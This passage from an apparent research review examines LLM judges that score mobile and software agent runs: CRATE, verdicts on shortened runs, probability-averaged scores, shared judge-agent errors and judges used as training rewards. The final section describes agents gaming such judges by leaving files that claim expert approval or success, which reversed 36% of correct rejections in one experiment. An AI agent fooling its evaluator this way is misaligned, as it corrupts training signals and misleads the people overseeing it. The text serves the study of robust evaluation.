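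Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation*, also turn screenshots into text before judging. Their method, CRATE, describes what each action should do, based on the action and the screen before it. A second call uses these descriptions and the final screenshot to judge whether the run succeeded.

CRATE therefore infers each step's consequence instead of observing it. In the appointment run, it would see the command to set 15 May and could report that the date was wrong. If the command had been right but the calendar had failed to save the change, CRATE would probably describe the change as successful. The last screenshot might show only the sent email, which would not reveal the failure.

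CRATE agreed with the benchmark's own checks on 93.0% of 116 runs from AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks. A smaller test on 62 real-phone runs measured how much the step descriptions contribute. The counts below are calculated from the paper's results with Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the judge.

| What the judge received | Successes recognized, of 24 | Failed runs accepted, of 38 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
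| Step descriptions and final screenshot (CRATE) | 22 | 8 | 83.9% |
| All screenshots and actions at once | 24 | 26 | 58.1% |
| Final screenshot only | 15 | 2 | 82.2% |

With the step descriptions, the judge recognized seven more successes than with the final screenshot alone, but it also accepted six more failures. This tradeoff could be bad for training. The judge accepted most failures when it had all the raw screenshots, so more information made its verdicts worse when it could not process that information well.

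### Verdicts on shortened runs

Judges often see long runs in shortened form. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) measured how much this reduces the number of correct verdicts. They took 2,203 test cases from four benchmarks and hid part of each run in three ways. One version combined several actions into one, another showed only the result of work delegated to a second agent, and a third removed part of the earlier history. Seven models judged the full and shortened versions.

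Of the verdicts that were correct on the full run, 31.0% became wrong or missing with combined actions, 30.9% with delegated work and 20.3% with shortened history. With combined actions, judges that answered directly gave a wrong verdict in 15.8% of these cases and no verdict in 0.7%. Judges that first had to assess whether the evidence was sufficient gave a wrong verdict in 10.6% and no verdict in 24.0%.

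The second kind of judge more often fails to give a verdict, but it may be safer for training because a developer can discard a run that has no verdict or send it to a person, whereas a wrong verdict becomes a wrong label. The comparison is not exact, because the two groups of judges were initially correct on somewhat different cases.

Restoring the hidden part recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts, though some would have come back anyway. In a smaller test with two models, asking again with the same shortened run recovered 23% to 33%, restoring only the names of the actions and tools recovered 34% to 54%, and restoring everything recovered 74% to 83%. This suggests that the arguments and responses matter a great deal, as they do in the appointment run, where a record listing only "set date, send email" would hide the mistake.

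One version of the judge could request the missing parts, but it still lost 25.0% of its correct verdicts when actions were combined, compared with 16.4% for the judges that answered directly. A judge has to detect that something is missing before it can request it, and a shortened run can look complete.

The history test replaced earlier events with a marker instead of a written summary. A good summary would preserve more information, but one written by the agent could introduce false claims. If the summary contained "appointment moved to 14 May", the judge would have no obvious reason to ask for the original command.

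### Finer scores from the same evidence

In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) instead try to get more information from a judge without giving it new evidence. A judge that scores runs from 1 to 5 normally reports only its most likely score. Suppose it assigns one run a probability of 0.6 for a 4 and 0.4 for a 5, and another run 0.9 for a 4 and 0.1 for a 5. Both runs get a 4, although their average scores are 4.4 and 4.1.

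Kwok and colleagues use the average. They also ask the judge several times and give it several criteria:

$$\bar v_{ij}=\sum_{g}p_{ij}(g)\,v_g,\qquad R=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bar v_{ij}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of criteria and $n$ is the number of repetitions. When the judge applies criterion $i$ for the $j$-th time, it assigns probability $p_{ij}(g)$ to score level $g$, which has value $v_g$. The average score under these probabilities is $\bar v_{ij}$, and the run's final score $R$ is the average over all criteria and repetitions.

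On terminal tasks, the judge had to score a successful run higher than a failed one. Using 20 score levels raised its accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. In another test, using three separate criteria gave 78.3% accuracy, compared with at most 76.4% for any one of them.

Much of the benefit comes from breaking ties. For one pair of runs, an ordinary judge preferred the right run 12 times out of 100 and scored the two equally the other 88 times. With averages over 20 levels, it preferred the right run 77 times and the wrong one 23 times. This is better than breaking the ties with a coin flip, which would give about 56 right choices, but it turned some harmless ties into errors.

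Kwok and colleagues say finer scores give the judge no new information about the run, and repetition reduces random variation but not bias. If the judge sees only the narration of the appointment run, asking it a hundred times will give a more precise estimate of how convincing the narration is.

The scores can also rise without real progress. Kwok and colleagues scored runs at successive points and found that the rank correlation between score and step order was 0.848 for successful runs and 0.769 for failed ones. A rising score is therefore weak evidence that an agent will succeed, since the judge may be responding to the amount of work done.

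### Cost, disturbance and lost evidence

Active judging takes a lot of compute because every check requires another model call and often a response from the environment. If a judge made 30 tool calls for each of the 10,000 runs in one round of Choudhury's training, it would make 300,000 calls. Investigating every step separately would require many more.

Repeated scoring also adds to the computation. Kwok and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons by comparing every run with only a few leading ones. With 20 runs and three leaders, this takes 74 comparisons instead of 190. But they usually score each comparison eight times on each of three criteria, which makes 24 scoring passes per comparison and 1,776 for one task.

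A judge's checks can also change what it measures. Opening an unread message may mark it as read, and running a program may create or delete files. You et al. describe judges that test software by operating it, which helps find faults but is risky on a live system. A judge that tested a "cancel" button in the appointment system could cancel the appointment. Developers can avoid this by giving the judge read-only access or a copy of the environment, though making a copy involves the same difficulties as restoring an environment for replays.

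Other evidence disappears before the judge starts. If the agent had set 15 May, emailed the customer and then corrected the calendar, a judge that checked the calendar at the end would find the right date and miss the earlier error. Websites also change on their own, so Nam and colleagues use saved screenshots. These preserve what the agent saw but leave out anything it never opened. A snapshot of the environment after every step would preserve more, but it would require more storage and further access for the judge.

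### When judge and agent make the same mistake

Evidence is less helpful if the judge misreads it in the same way as the agent. Suppose a customer in Sydney wants an appointment on 14 May, and the agent books one that the calendar stores as "14 May, 23:30 UTC". In Sydney, that is 9:30 am on 15 May. If the agent overlooks the time zone, a judge built on the same model may query the calendar, read "14 May" and pass the run.

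False acceptances can become much more common when the judge shares the agent's mistakes. If an agent fails 20% of its runs and a judge independently misses a tenth of the failures, the judge wrongly accepts 2% of all runs. If half of the failures come from a misunderstanding that the judge shares, and it misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, it wrongly accepts 11% of all runs.

The experiments contain only indirect evidence on how often this happens. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, Sonnet 4.6 had produced the runs for the terminal and software-repair tasks, and its verdicts on those runs changed less often than Opus's. This may mean that Sonnet favoured its own work. But its correct verdicts also changed less often than Opus's on the other three sets of tasks, so it may simply have been less deferential.

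CRATE's AndroidWorld test used Qwen2.5-VL-72B as both agent and judge. As a judge, it had a higher F1 score (0.833) than GPT-4o (0.756). It also did better than GPT-4o on the real-phone runs, which came from a different agent, so its advantage did not depend on judging its own model's work. Even so, a model can be the better judge overall and still miss the errors it tends to make itself. A judge from another family should help, but models trained on similar data may still share misunderstandings. A program that converts the stored time to Sydney time would catch the error regardless of which model made it.

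### Using these judges in training

Kwok and colleagues used their judge to train policies as well as to compare finished runs. In a simulated robot task, the judge estimated progress from images, and training added this estimate to the environment's reward:

$$r_t=r_t^{\text{env}}+\lambda\rho_t,$$

where $\rho_t$ is the estimated progress and $\lambda$ its weight. Training reached the same success rates with about 1.8 times fewer steps in the environment, and final success rose from 69% to 76%. In mathematics, adding the judge's score for reasoning to the usual rewards for correct and properly formatted answers reduced the training steps needed by about 10%.

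The robot reward could still encourage a policy to stay in a state that looks almost finished instead of finishing the task, because it rewards a high progress estimate at every step. RePro avoids this problem by rewarding changes in progress. Both experiments also kept a reward for actual success, so they do not show what would happen if the judge's score were the only reward.

The judges in EVIDENT, CRATE and the shortened-run study only evaluated finished runs, as did the tool-using judges in Brown and colleagues' experiment. Yang and colleagues state that they have not explored using CRATE as a reward during training. The trained policies therefore provide evidence for scoring by a judge that reads text or images, but little evidence about a judge that investigates for itself.

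Training against an investigating judge would give the agent a new way to hack its reward, because the agent can often write to the places where the judge looks. It could leave a file claiming that an expert had approved the work. On the software-repair tasks, notes claiming success reversed 36% of the judges' correct rejections, so training could reinforce this behaviour if the agent ever tried it. A judge that reads the calendar through its own account would be harder to fool than one that also trusts every file in the workspace. Brown and colleagues cite earlier work on coding agents, *The Verification Horizon* (2026), in which judges built to use tools became less robust as a policy trained against them.
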